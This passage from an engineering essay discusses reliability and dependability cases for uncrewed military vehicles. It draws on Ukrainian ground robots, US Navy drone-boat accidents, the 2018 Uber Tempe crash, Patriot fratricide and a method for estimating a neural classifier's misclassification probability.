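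The calculation also assumes that stoppages occur independently and at a constant rate, that the duty cycle stays the same, and that removing the crew neither causes nor prevents stoppages. The last assumption is the weakest, because a remote operator might clear some faults by restarting a computer, which would raise the figure, but small faults that a driver would have noticed could grow into large ones. The calculation also leaves out cases where a working vehicle gets stuck in mud and a crew might have dug it out.

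A robot's availability also depends on how quickly it can be repaired after a mission. In the Modern War Institute's *Networked for War*, Jorge Rivero, a former US Marine bomb-disposal technician, recalls that teams in Iraq and Afghanistan sent broken robots back to their manufacturers in Massachusetts. Ukrainian brigades have workshops of ten to twelve people near the front that can often repair a robot within hours. A robot that fails after every 20 hours of use, and runs continuously between repairs, is available 80% of the time if each repair takes five hours, but only about 11% of the time if it takes a week.

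### When the link goes

Most uncrewed ground vehicles still have a driver some kilometres away, so every mission depends on the link between them. Ukrainska Pravda reported that when Russia tested its Uran-9 combat robot in Syria, the link worked over only 300 to 500 metres in towns and dropped out for one to 90 minutes. Rivero operated a bomb-disposal robot in Afghanistan in 2013, and his team's missions failed most often because of lost communication.

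Ukrainian units have improved on this by switching between radio, Starlink satellite terminals, fibre-optic cable and relays carried by aerial drones. They have also sent their robots further. According to Bidochko, many early robots were designed to be controlled from two to five kilometres away, whereas supply routes now run 15 to 20 kilometres through the area under fire. One evacuation near Pokrovsk covered about 12 kilometres each way and took 12 hours. The robot briefly lost its link and was hit by a drone, but it brought the casualty back alive.

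A dependability case would therefore need a duty cycle that specifies radio conditions as well as roads and gradients. The customer for the utility vehicle could base its duty cycle on three years of recorded use because terrain changes little, but an enemy can change radio conditions in a week. Since mid-2026, Russia has used dedicated equipment to jam the satellite frequencies that Starlink terminals use.

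Link loss can also stop many vehicles at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. If two uncrewed vehicles each have an 84% chance of completing a mission and fail independently, both will fail only about 2.6% of the time. But if one jammer covers the route, sending a second vehicle may barely improve the chance that at least one completes the mission. In an extreme case in February 2026, most Russian units lost access to Starlink and had to go back to shorter-range radio.

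Designers also have to decide what a vehicle should do when it loses its link. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, says in Euromaidan Press' *Problem with Ukraine’s 25,000 combat robots isn’t hardware* that a disconnected robot either stops or enters an uncontrolled state. Developers are working on robots that can continue or turn back by themselves. Some underwater vehicles can simply drop a weight and float to the surface, but land vehicles have no equally good default. Stopping protects people in front of the robot but may leave a wounded passenger in the open, a danger that The Strategist's *Ground robots are transforming battle-casualty evacuation in Ukraine* describes. The safety case and the dependability case could easily support different choices.

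A stranded vehicle can be recovered only if someone can reach it, and it has to be worth recovering. When Rivero's robot lost its link, his team leader sometimes had to walk up to the bomb and disarm it by hand, which the robot was supposed to prevent. Ukrainian units often accept the loss and send another robot. Bidochko describes a soldier who was trapped for 33 days and rescued by the seventh robot, after the first six had been destroyed. For cheap robots, it may make more sense to write the reliability requirement for the delivery or rescue than for each vehicle. An army with a few expensive vehicles is much less able to take this approach.

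Abandoning a vehicle can also expose the data it carries. *A pragmatic mission-centric approach to ICT risk and security* (Mancini, 2023) studied a proposed Norwegian fleet of uncrewed mine-hunting vessels carrying classified descriptions of mines. An opponent would have the time and opportunity to steal this data from an unattended vessel, and could then redesign its mines so that the fleet would miss them. Mancini judged the overall risk of using fully autonomous vessels for the mission to be unacceptable.

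### Two accidents off California

The US Navy had a different kind of problem in 2025 when it tested uncrewed boats with parts from several companies. The tests were part of Replicator, a Pentagon programme to buy thousands of drones quickly. BlackSea Technologies built one type of boat, the Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC), and its rival Saronic built another. L3Harris and Anduril supplied competing software that let GARCs steer themselves.

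The first accident happened on 23 June, as support boats towed GARCs out of a marina in California. The fullest account is in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, which Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026) quotes at length. The drones' engines were in neutral, and their autonomy mode was supposed to stay off until they were well out to sea. One GARC running L3Harris software lurched forward while still attached to its towboat. Its autonomy mode had come on, and the software required it to stay 80 metres from all other objects.

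The GARC sped up and slowed down, then swung from side to side in front of the towboat and capsized it. The towboat's captain, who had no way to take control of the GARC, fell into the water. The GARC then turned back towards him, for reasons that remain unclear. Another captain moved his boat between them, and a third boat pulled the man from the water. The episode lasted three minutes, and he had no serious injuries.

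Investigators found that an operator on the dock had accidentally sent a command that disabled the lock on autonomy mode. L3Harris said the operator did not work for the company. The Navy's preliminary explanation was that an "inadvertent command" had turned on the engine (DefenseScoop, *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*).

These explanations are incomplete, because unlocking a mode is different from switching it on. *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025), a Reuters report published in Dawn, may explain part of this. It cites a person with direct knowledge who blamed both of that summer's accidents on human error combined with software failures, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and the external autonomy software. The distance rule may have made things worse. A tow rope would probably have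 held the drone well within 80 metres of another boat, so even software working as designed could not have obeyed the rule. That would be a functional insufficiency, though the investigators' published findings do not settle the point.

In the second accident, in July, one drone boat stalled during a test. While officials were trying to fix a software fault, another boat hit its starboard side and flew over its deck. According to Reuters, Saronic had built one boat and BlackSea the other. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes the stationary boat as adrift and the other as approaching at high speed. The Navy and both builders declined to comment, and there appears to be no public explanation of why the moving boat did not avoid the stationary one.

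After the capsizing, the Navy halted the activity for a safety review and added procedures. Engineers fitted a physical button to block accidental commands and made the boats display their current mode more prominently. The competing companies agreed to share safety lessons. After the collision, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit indefinitely paused a nearly $20 million contract with L3Harris. Reuters also reported that the Navy office buying the boats was under review after a series of setbacks.

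The rules for the UK utility vehicle discount human error, so the June accident might not count as a failure under them. But the button and the display were changes to the design, so an engineer who recorded only "operator error" would have missed a fixable design fault.

Having several suppliers makes such a fault easier to miss. BlackSea could have shown that its boat obeyed commands, and L3Harris that its software made the boat keep its distance, without either company testing what happened when someone unlocked the software during a tow. Even if each supplier makes a sound case for its own component, someone still has to make the case for the connections between them. Ukrainian units often integrate the parts themselves. The 93rd Brigade builds its own control board to fit many models of robot, and adds cameras and Starlink terminals. Some soldiers have found that a robot's radio controls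 stop working when a friendly drone flies nearby, a problem that neither manufacturer would find by testing its own machine alone.

### New entries in the register

An uncrewed version of the utility vehicle would keep all the mechanical risks in the existing register, including the brake risk. The register would also need at least four more entries, and most of the evidence for them would have to come from tests that a crewed vehicle does not need.

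| Risk | Possible treatment | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle loses its link | Several kinds of link, with automatic switching | Trials over full-length routes with jamming, and a record of every dropout in service |
| It behaves badly without the link | A planned response for each situation, such as stopping or turning back | Deliberate disconnections on slopes, under tow and with a casualty aboard |
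| Nobody can recover it | A second vehicle that can tow it, and remote erasure of data | Timed recoveries without sending people into the danger area |
| Different suppliers' software conflicts | One organisation responsible for all the connections | Joint tests that include valid commands sent at the wrong time |

None of these risks requires machine learning. People drive most Ukrainian ground robots by video, and Bidochko cites the head of a robotics company, who estimates that at most 1% of the technological systems used in combat are truly autonomous. The boats did steer themselves, but a mistaken command and a fixed distance rule could cause the same kind of accident in a vehicle that uses no machine learning.

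## The 2018 Uber test-vehicle crash: a death with no failed part

On 18 March 2018 a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. No part had broken, and nobody had sent a mistaken command like the one that began the capsizing in California. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own experimental driving system. It could drive itself only on routes that Uber had already mapped, and an employee sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency.

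### The last six seconds

The pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, was pushing a bicycle across the street away from any crosswalk, according to KPBS (2019). The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), sets out what the car's computers recorded. Radar detected Herzberg when the car was about 107 metres away, and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, detected her shortly afterwards.

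| Seconds before impact | Label given to Herzberg | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane beside the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the lane beside the car's |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane beside the car's |
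| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a goal that depended on its label. It generally gave vehicles and bicycles in a lane the goal of following that lane. It gave unknown objects no goal and treated them as stationary. Each time Herzberg's label changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions, which were the only sign that she was moving across the road.

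The label "pedestrian" might have helped, because the software could predict a crossing from a pedestrian's movements if the label stayed the same. But the software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* states that "the system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

With 1.5 seconds left, the software planned to steer around Herzberg. By 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible, and the situation had become what Uber defined as an emergency, in which avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 m/s² or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency the software held back the brakes for one second, without alerting the operator, while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. After that second, it braked if the car could still avoid the collision within both limits. Otherwise it sounded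 an alert and slowed gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

The one-second delay may have mattered less than the limit on how fast braking could build up. When the emergency began, the car was travelling at 43 mph and, judging by the recorded speeds, was about 22 metres from the point of impact. With instant braking at 7 m/s², it would have needed almost 27 metres to stop, so it would have hit Herzberg at about 18 mph. But with the limit on build-up, the brakes would have needed more than a second to reach full strength, and the car would have hit her at around 30 mph even without the delay. These rough figures ignore the extra moment Herzberg would have had to get clear.

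Volvo's own emergency braking was off. Uber's system disabled it whenever the car drove itself, because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and the car was travelling at about the 43 mph limit of Volvo's pedestrian braking, so real results might have been worse. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, repeated the scenario on a closed course with a moving dummy. The standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

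### Looking for the broken part

Suppose an engineer had carried out a conventional failure mode analysis of the car before the test.

| Part | Typical failure | What happened in Tempe |
|---|---|---|
| Radar and lidar | Lose the signal | Both detected Herzberg more than five seconds before impact |
| Classification software | Stops producing labels | Produced labels throughout, but never "pedestrian" |
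| Path prediction | Stops updating | Kept updating, according to its rules |
| Brakes | Lose pressure | Worked, but got no command to brake hard |
| Volvo's emergency braking | Fails to activate | Off, as intended |
| Alert to the operator | Stays silent | Sounded, as designed |

The NTSB found no mechanical defect that could have affected the car's performance, and the driving system reported no sensor or system failures.

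A careful engineer would also have listed "gives the wrong label" as a failure mode, but would probably have ranked it low, because the table would have shown the operator as the safeguard and a wrong label lasting a fraction of a second looks harmless. The danger came from labels that kept changing, combined with a rule that discarded an object's history at each change. Failure mode analysis usually considers one failure at a time. A fault tree can show combinations, but an analyst would have had to include the history rule as a cause even though it was not a fault.

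The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system as the probable cause, so the rule on human error used for the utility vehicle could have kept the crash out of the reliability figures.

### Situations instead of parts

Four years after the crash, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published a car industry standard for this kind of problem, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, usually known as ISO 21448. ISO (2022) covers functional insufficiencies of both specification and performance, and the Tempe crash involved both. Uber's specification made no provision for people crossing away from crosswalks, and it required the software to discard history. The performance insufficiency was in the classification, which was not good enough to keep the labels from changing.

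According to BSI, the British standards body, the standard also covers misuse that designers could reasonably foresee. It complements failure analysis, which a self-driving car still needs for its brakes.

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios into four groups, by whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous. For the Tempe car, the groups might have looked like this.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
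|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Someone uses a crosswalk in daylight | Someone crosses between crosswalks |
| **Unknown** | Someone carries an open umbrella over a crosswalk, which nobody has tested but the car handles well | Someone pushes a bicycle across the road at night, and the label keeps changing |

Engineers try to shrink both hazardous groups. They can redesign the system to handle a known hazard, or forbid the car to operate where the hazard occurs. They have to search for unknown hazards using simulations, test tracks and road trials. According to ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, they look for triggering conditions, the features of a scenario that set off a reaction which could lead to harm. They then have to show that the car is safe in known scenarios and unlikely enough to meet an unknown, unsafe one.

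For a dependability case, this means that engineers filling the risk register have to ask in which situations correct operation is not good enough, as well as what can break. A vehicle has a finite number of parts, and a bill of materials shows whether the analysis has covered them all. There is no equivalent list of situations, so it is much harder to show that the search was thorough.

Road experience provides only limited evidence of safety. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. By the same formula as for the utility vehicle's trials, 50,000 trips without a fatal collision show with 95% confidence only that the rate of fatal collisions is below about one in 17,000 trips. Even this assumes that the software stayed the same and that operators never intervened to prevent a fatal collision.

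### The supervisor as a component

Unlike the utility vehicle's contractor, Uber trained and employed the person at the wheel, and its design relied on her as the main safeguard in an emergency. Her supervision was part of the system, so a failure of that supervision belonged in the register.

The design also gave the operator very little time. When the software registered the emergency, the car was 22 metres from the point of impact and needed about 21 metres to stop, even with the hardest braking the road surface allowed. That left less than a tenth of a second to react, and the alert came a second later. To stop in time, the operator had to notice the danger before the software registered it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond.

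The vehicle's operator was inattentive. She had placed her phone, which was streaming a television show, at the bottom of the centre console, and she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards that spot. She looked there 23 times in the last three minutes before the impact. She looked down about six seconds before the impact, looked up about one second before it and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

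The operator's record would have looked good in a dependability case. She had completed a three-week training programme, driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode and received a performance award. A camera facing her seat provided better evidence, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. When they checked operators' videos between April 2017 and February 2018, they found 18 people breaking the ban on phones. Uber retrained nine and dismissed nine. These findings were a clear warning that the safeguard was unreliable.

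Uber had also weakened it. Less than five months before the crash, the company went from two people per car to one, while General Motors' Cruise used two, according to Fortune (2019). Uber told the NTSB that a new tablet had simplified the second person's job of logging unusual events, and that using one person allowed it to run more test cars. But the second person had also served as an extra observer.

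Psychologists call the operator's problem automation complacency, meaning that people monitor an automated system less carefully than they should. The NTSB cites a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh that found complacency when people monitored several simulated industrial systems, and later work that found it in air traffic control. The effect is weaker in simple tasks. People are also worse at detecting a system's failures when they are rare, so supervision may get worse as the system improves.

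Suppose a driving system makes a dangerous error every 1,000 km and its supervisor catches 90% of them. One error per 10,000 km gets through. Engineers then make the system ten times better, but the supervisor relaxes and catches only half of its errors. Now one error per 20,000 km gets through, so the system and supervisor together are only twice as good. An engineer who assumed the supervisor would still catch 90% would have predicted one per 100,000 km. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why engineers should test the system and its supervisor together, and repeat the test after each major improvement.

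Training alone is unlikely to solve this. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that interfaces contribute to automation bias (excessive reliance on a machine's output) even among people as highly trained as pilots. After the crash, Uber put a second person back in each car and installed a camera system that chimes when the driver looks away for several seconds and reports the lapse to a supervisor. The NTSB said these changes began to address the weaknesses. The system also counts the lapses in every shift, and that count is much better evidence for a dependability case than a training certificate.

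### Patriot, 2003

The US Army had the same problem 15 years earlier with Patriot, a ground-based system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. Patriot's automatic mode did not depend on machine learning. Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, reports in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that its rules for engaging targets came from Safeguard, an American missile defence system of the early 1970s.

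During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot units engaged 11 targets. Nine were ballistic missiles, and the other two were a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18. Three aircrew died (Hawley, 2007, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*).

In the Tornado's case, a part probably did fail. The battery's system classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The British inquiry's list of contributory factors, summarised for Parliament in Hansard (2004), includes the failure of the aircraft's identification equipment, which should have marked it as friendly. FlightGlobal (2004) reports that the crew had no way of knowing this, because the equipment seemed to be working normally. But the list also includes Patriot's broad criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles, which covered missiles from all over the world, according to The Cove,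 an Australian Army website. The Ministry of Defence's *Military Aircraft Accident Summary* adds crew training, firing doctrine and the fact that the battery was operating autonomously.

The loss of the F/A-18 is a closer parallel to the Tempe crash. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders kept launchers on standby so that people could check again before Patriot fired. Radar interference then produced a false missile track, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The standby precaution had become part of the sequence that led to the second accident. Hawley's account suggests that the officer either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure.

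The American units shot down two friendly aircraft and had only nine enemy missiles to engage, so 18% of their targets were friendly. With 900 missiles, the same two errors would have been about 0.2% of engagements. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition flights during the campaign. That makes the error rate about one in 20,000 flights, which might look excellent in a specification, but flights are only a rough measure of exposure because some aircraft never came near a battery and others passed several. The Board judged that the largely automatic procedure suited heavy missile attacks and was a poor match for Iraq, where the operational profile had changed but people still used the equipment in the same way.

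Earlier operational tests had shown the Army that Patriot misclassified targets, but software upgrades did not fully fix the problem, and operator training did not cover it. In ISO 21448 terms, this was a known hazardous scenario. Hawley concluded that the hardware and crew together were not reliable enough at classifying and identifying targets. He had argued against the automatic mode since the early 1990s, so he had a position to defend, but the Defense Science Board also recommended giving operators more control.

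Patriot's manufacturer has described it as automated with a human override, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. But Breaking Defense quotes Hawley's view that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is, in practice, fully automated. A dependability case should therefore count an override as a safeguard only if trials show that crews notice errors and intervene in time.

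### How much ordinary engineering would have caught

A systems engineer might object that the Tempe crash called for better use of existing methods, not a new one. Appicharla (2024), in *Accident Case Study Analysis of Developmental Automated Driving System Collison*, recommends that organisations running trials write a concept of operations, which describes how people and technology will work together. This would help expose hazards where their responsibilities meet. He also warns that people who know how an accident ended tend to overestimate what they could have foreseen.

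Uber cannot easily claim that the system's flaws were visible only in hindsight. The company trained operators to watch for jaywalkers, using motorised dummies on a closed course, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered jaywalkers on the road. Uber could easily have written a requirement to handle people crossing anywhere. Reviewers could also have asked what happened to an object's history when its label changed, or who would brake during the one-second delay.

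Many of the repairs were conventional too. Uber's engineers made the software keep an object's history, allowed for jaywalkers, removed the delay and let braking build up four times as fast. They also changed their radars' frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. When Uber ran the revised software on the sensor data from the crash, it identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the impact and began braking more than four seconds before it. This result is encouraging but weak evidence, because the engineers already knew which crash the software had to avoid.

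Removing the delay also affected the trade-off between safety and dependability, because Uber had added the delay to stop false alarms from making the car brake hard. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after the change, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop. The result might be very different for a supply truck travelling faster across rough country.

The objection holds for most of what went wrong in Tempe, because people wrote the rules and others could have reviewed them. Patriot shows that finding a hazard is not enough if nobody acts on it. The objection is much weaker for the changing labels. The NTSB notes that such driving systems rely on machine learning. No design review would reveal when a trained classifier will label a woman with a bicycle a "vehicle". Good specifications can make a system more tolerant of wrong labels, as Uber's revised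 software was, but engineers still need to measure how often the labels are wrong and in what conditions.

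## An underwater vehicle with learned vision: estimating its failure probability

A classifier's error rate in use depends as much on the inputs it receives as on how well it works. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to estimate this rate, which a team led from the University of Liverpool developed and tried on a simulated underwater vehicle. Dstl, the defence laboratory that had warned about the Ajax calculator, paid for part of the work and employs two of the authors. The paper makes a safety argument for one learned component, which is much less than a dependability case for a vehicle, but such a case could use the estimated error rate.

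### From a mission to a tolerable error rate

The vehicle is a BlueROV2, a small underwater robot with a stereo camera and sonar. It follows a planned route, recognises six objects (its own docking cage, an oil barrel, a pipe, a floating ball, a gas canister and a gas tank), keeps a safe distance from them and docks by itself. It recognises the objects using YOLOv3, a neural network trained on labelled images.

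The team began with a hazard and operability study, a method from the chemical industry. For each flow of data inside the vehicle, engineers ask what would happen if the data arrived late, went missing or had the wrong value. A wrong value in the flow from object recognition to route planning means a misclassification. The team listed erratic navigation, collision and a failed inspection among the consequences. Possible mitigations included acoustic guidance and keeping further away when the network's confidence is low.

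The team then linked causes to consequences in a fault tree, with the loss of a safe distance at the top. Working down the tree gives the error rate that the mission can tolerate. Suppose that operators accept a vehicle coming too close to an object on one mission in 100, and that this happens only if the network mislabels an object and the acoustic guidance also fails. If the guidance fails one time in 20, independently of the network, the network can mislabel an object on up to 20 missions in 100. With ten objects per mission, the limit is about 0.02 errors per object.

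These figures are invented, and a real project would need a source for the one in 100. Dong and colleagues suggest basing it on the performance of human divers and remote operators, much as civil aviation based its targets on past accident rates. They warn that few records of that performance may exist and urge operators to start collecting them.

### Cells, weights and error rates

The probability of misclassification per random input is the quantity to compare with the limit. It is the chance that the network mislabels the next input, if each kind of input arrives as often as it does in real use.

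To estimate the failure probability, the team divides all possible inputs into small cells. Every input in a cell should have the same correct label, so a cell has to be smaller than the gap between inputs with different labels. In a demonstration that used points on a square instead of images, the team estimated this gap as 0.004013, so it used 62,500 cells, each 0.004 wide.

The team next estimates the operational profile, which here means the share of inputs that will fall in each cell. They use kernel density estimation, which places a small smooth hump over every recorded input and adds up the humps, so cells near many recorded inputs get large weights. These inputs are fairly easy to collect because they don't need labels.

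The team then draws random inputs from each cell and counts how many the network mislabels. If the cell contains labelled examples, the team takes the correct label from them. If those examples disagree, the team conservatively sets the cell's error rate to 1. If the cell has no labelled examples, the team treats the label the network gives most often as correct.

The last step multiplies each cell's weight *w* by its error rate *e* and adds the results:

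probability of misclassification = *w*₁*e*₁ + *w*₂*e*₂ + … + *w*ₘ*e*ₘ

The weights and error rates are themselves estimates, so the team also carries their variances through the sum to get an upper confidence bound.

### The same network in murkier water

Three large cells are enough to show how much the weights matter. Suppose a navy tests its vehicle in one theatre and then sends it to another, where rivers wash silt into the sea.

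| Water | Error rate | Share of inputs, first theatre | Share of inputs, second theatre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.001 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Cloudy | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Full of silt | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.30 |

In the first theatre, the probability of misclassification is

0.70 × 0.001 + 0.25 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.0132

In the second, it is

0.40 × 0.001 + 0.30 × 0.01 + 0.30 × 0.2 = 0.0634

The unchanged network makes almost five times as many errors in the second theatre as in the first. It meets the fault tree's limit of 0.02 in the first theatre but exceeds it in the second. Researchers call such a change in the mix of inputs "distribution shift". The portable radars had a similar problem when a few of them drew power from vehicles and their regulation boards began to fail.

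A reliability claim therefore has to include the operational profile it is based on. "The network mislabels 1.3% of objects" is incomplete without that profile, just as a failure rate for brakes is incomplete without the terrain.

The cell-by-cell results are still useful after the move. If the navy knows how common silt is in the second theatre, it can reweight the results without repeating the tests, as long as the error rate within each kind of water stays the same. It cannot adjust an overall accuracy figure in this way.

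The uncertainty also grows. In a trial of 1,000 images from the first theatre, only about 50 would show silty water. Ten errors in those 50 would give the error rate of 0.2, with a standard error of about 0.057. Multiplied by the cell's weight in each estimate, that standard error contributes 0.003 to the standard error of the first estimate and 0.017 to that of the second. With the other two kinds of water included, the band around the estimate becomes about five times wider, because the navy has hardly tested the conditions that now matter most. If the second theatre has a condition that fits none of the cells, such as ice, the old results provide no evidence about it.

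### What the experiments found

The team applied the method to three artificial sets of points and to two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour images in ten classes). The figures below are for networks trained in the ordinary way.

| Data | Error rate on test data | Estimated probability of misclassification |
|---|---|---|
| Points, demonstration set | 1.8% | 0.49% |
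| Points, sparse set | 8.0% | 0.83% |
| Points, dense set | 0.79% | 0.52% |
| MNIST | 2.35% | 0.047% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.5% | 31.5% |

If the test data are a fair sample of real use, the test error estimates the same probability, so the two columns should roughly agree. But the new estimate is about 50 times lower than the test error for the digits and almost four times higher for the colour images.

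Dong and colleagues say the figures for points are low because networks trained on such simple data cope unusually well with small changes. The rule for empty cells may also contribute. If a network is wrong throughout an empty cell, the method treats the network's own majority vote as the correct label and so counts no errors there. The gap is smallest for the dense set, which fits this explanation. Dong and colleagues admit that the rule is a strong assumption if a network performs very badly in some region.

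For the digits, they point to very uneven weights. For the colour images, the method counts errors on randomly altered versions of each image, which ordinary networks often get wrong. A real camera might not produce such alterations. Retraining on deliberately altered images cut the CIFAR-10 estimate to 9.7%, even though the test error nearly doubled to 16.3%.

These gaps suggest that the method is better for comparing two versions of a network than for estimating the absolute probability that a fault tree requires.

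The stated uncertainty also needs care, because the variance and upper bound for the demonstration set don't match. The paper gives an estimate of 0.004891, a variance of 0.000004 and a 97.5% upper bound of 0.004899, and it calculates the bound as the estimate plus 1.96 standard deviations. A variance of 0.000004 means a standard deviation of 0.002, which puts the bound at about 0.0088. The published bound fits only if 0.000004 is the standard deviation, so either the column has the wrong label or the bound is much too tight.

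The team tested the method on CORONET, a hospital decision tool, and got results equivalent to those from 100,000 direct random samples. This is evidence that the sampling and arithmetic are sound, but CORONET takes only 11 inputs.

### Too many possible images

An image from the underwater vehicle contains 256 × 256 pixels in three colours, or 196,608 numbers. Splitting the range of each number in two would produce so many cells that their total would have more than 59,000 digits. The team therefore used a second neural network to compress each image to eight numbers and estimated the profile from those. It then measured error rates only in a random selection of small regions around images rebuilt from the compressed data.

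The rebuilt images keep the main features of the objects but blur the background. This may be harmless in a clean simulated tank, but in the sea the background contains silt and shadows that could cause an error. The regions are also tiny, since no pixel can change by more than 0.06. If the vehicle turns slightly or a cloud passes over, most pixels may change by more than that. The team also assumes that all changes within a region are equally likely.

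The published confidence bounds for images leave these problems out. They cover only the uncertainty from sampling a limited number of regions, on the assumption that errors in the profile and in each region's error rate are negligible by comparison.

On the simulated vehicle, YOLOv3 had a mean average precision of 0.917 on test images, where 1 is perfect. It did best on the gas tank (0.993) and worst on the oil barrel (0.843). The team published the vehicle's estimated misclassification probability as curves that vary with the number of regions sampled, not as a single figure. The team also tried the method on a real wheeled robot that recognised five traffic signs.

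The profile is probably the hardest input to get for a defence vehicle. Dong and colleagues assume that their recorded images represent future use, but they note that developers often balance training images so that a network learns every class equally well. Equal numbers of pipes and barrels in a training set are poor evidence of how often a vehicle will meet each. They suggest reweighting the data, using records from similar equipment, asking experts, and updating the profile during operation with software that detects sudden changes. These suggestions are sensible for a vehicle that inspects the same pipelines every year, but a navy may have no records from the place where it next has to operate. Updating the profile during a mission may also reveal the problem only after the vehicle has started making mistakes.

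### From one image to a whole mission

A vehicle's camera takes many pictures of the same object, and successive pictures are nearly identical. Suppose the network labels each object by majority vote over five pictures, each with a 1% chance of a wrong label. If the errors are independent, the majority is wrong for about one object in 100,000, but if all five labels are always wrong together, for example because of the same patch of silt, it is wrong for one in 100.

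Dong and colleagues treat only the first picture of an object as an input, to avoid counting the same error repeatedly. This is reasonable for estimating the error rate, but it leaves out whether the network locates the object correctly, recognises it in time and keeps track of it, which they defer to later work. In Tempe, the car kept changing its label for Elaine Herzberg after first detecting her, so a measure based on the first picture would have missed much of what went wrong.

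Errors on different objects in one mission are also correlated, because the vehicle views them all through the same water. In the first theatre, with ten objects per mission, the network makes at least one error on about 12% of missions if clear, cloudy and silty water are thoroughly mixed along every route. If each mission instead takes place in one kind of water, the figure falls to about 7.5%, but 89% of the missions in silty water include an error. Sending a second vehicle with the same network into that water would help very little. The average error rate per object is 0.0132 in both cases, so a dependability case must also account for how errors cluster.

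Correlation between results also weakens test evidence. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) includes a separate probability that software fails again immediately after a failure. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines what happens when an assessor doubts that a classifier's successive results are independent. As the record without failures got longer, confidence in the classifier first rose and then fell, eventually towards zero. A very long run without failures could mean that the classifier is good or that conditions have been easy for a long time.

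### Miles without a death

Another approach is to ignore the network's workings, operate the whole vehicle and count failures. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of RAND, an American research organisation, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety this way. In 2013, about 1.09 people died per 100 million miles driven in the United States. By the zero-failure formula used for the utility vehicle, self-driving cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to give 95% confidence that they are at least as safe as human drivers. About 1,840 utility vehicles would together cover that distance in their 20-year lives.

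Measuring the death rate to within 20% takes much longer, because it requires about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that many deaths would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph. The RAND paper concluded that developers would need other ways to demonstrate safety. Schneier (2025) quoted this passage in *AI vs. Human Drivers*.

Engineers on the System Safety mailing list then argued about it in a thread called *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. Jones (2025) called the 400 years "just silly" and asked why anyone would use only 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove an hour a day for 250 days a year, they would cover the same distance in 14 years. Strigini (2025), of City St George's, University of London, replied that the RAND paper was about whether to allow mass operation. Checking a large fleet's record afterwards is easier. Aviation regulators can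 see that most airliners have turned out to be safe, but they have to certify a new type before it has a record.

Defence buyers are usually in the regulators' position, and their fleets may never be large enough for the easier task, so Strigini's side of the argument is the relevant one for them.

The problem was already familiar in aerospace. Ladkin (2025) complained that the RAND paper cited neither of two studies from almost 25 years earlier. One of them, which Strigini co-wrote in 1993, concluded that an airliner's flights before certification add almost nothing to confidence that accidents will occur less than once in a billion hours.

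### Adding what engineers already know

Before a car goes on the road, engineers have evidence from design reviews, simulations and tests of its safety systems, and Bayesian statistics can combine this evidence with the driving record. But the full Bayesian model that Revie avoided is risky here, because with few or no failures the result depends heavily on the shape of the distribution that the assessor assumes for the failure rate. An assessor who picks a shape for convenience may be adding unjustified confidence.

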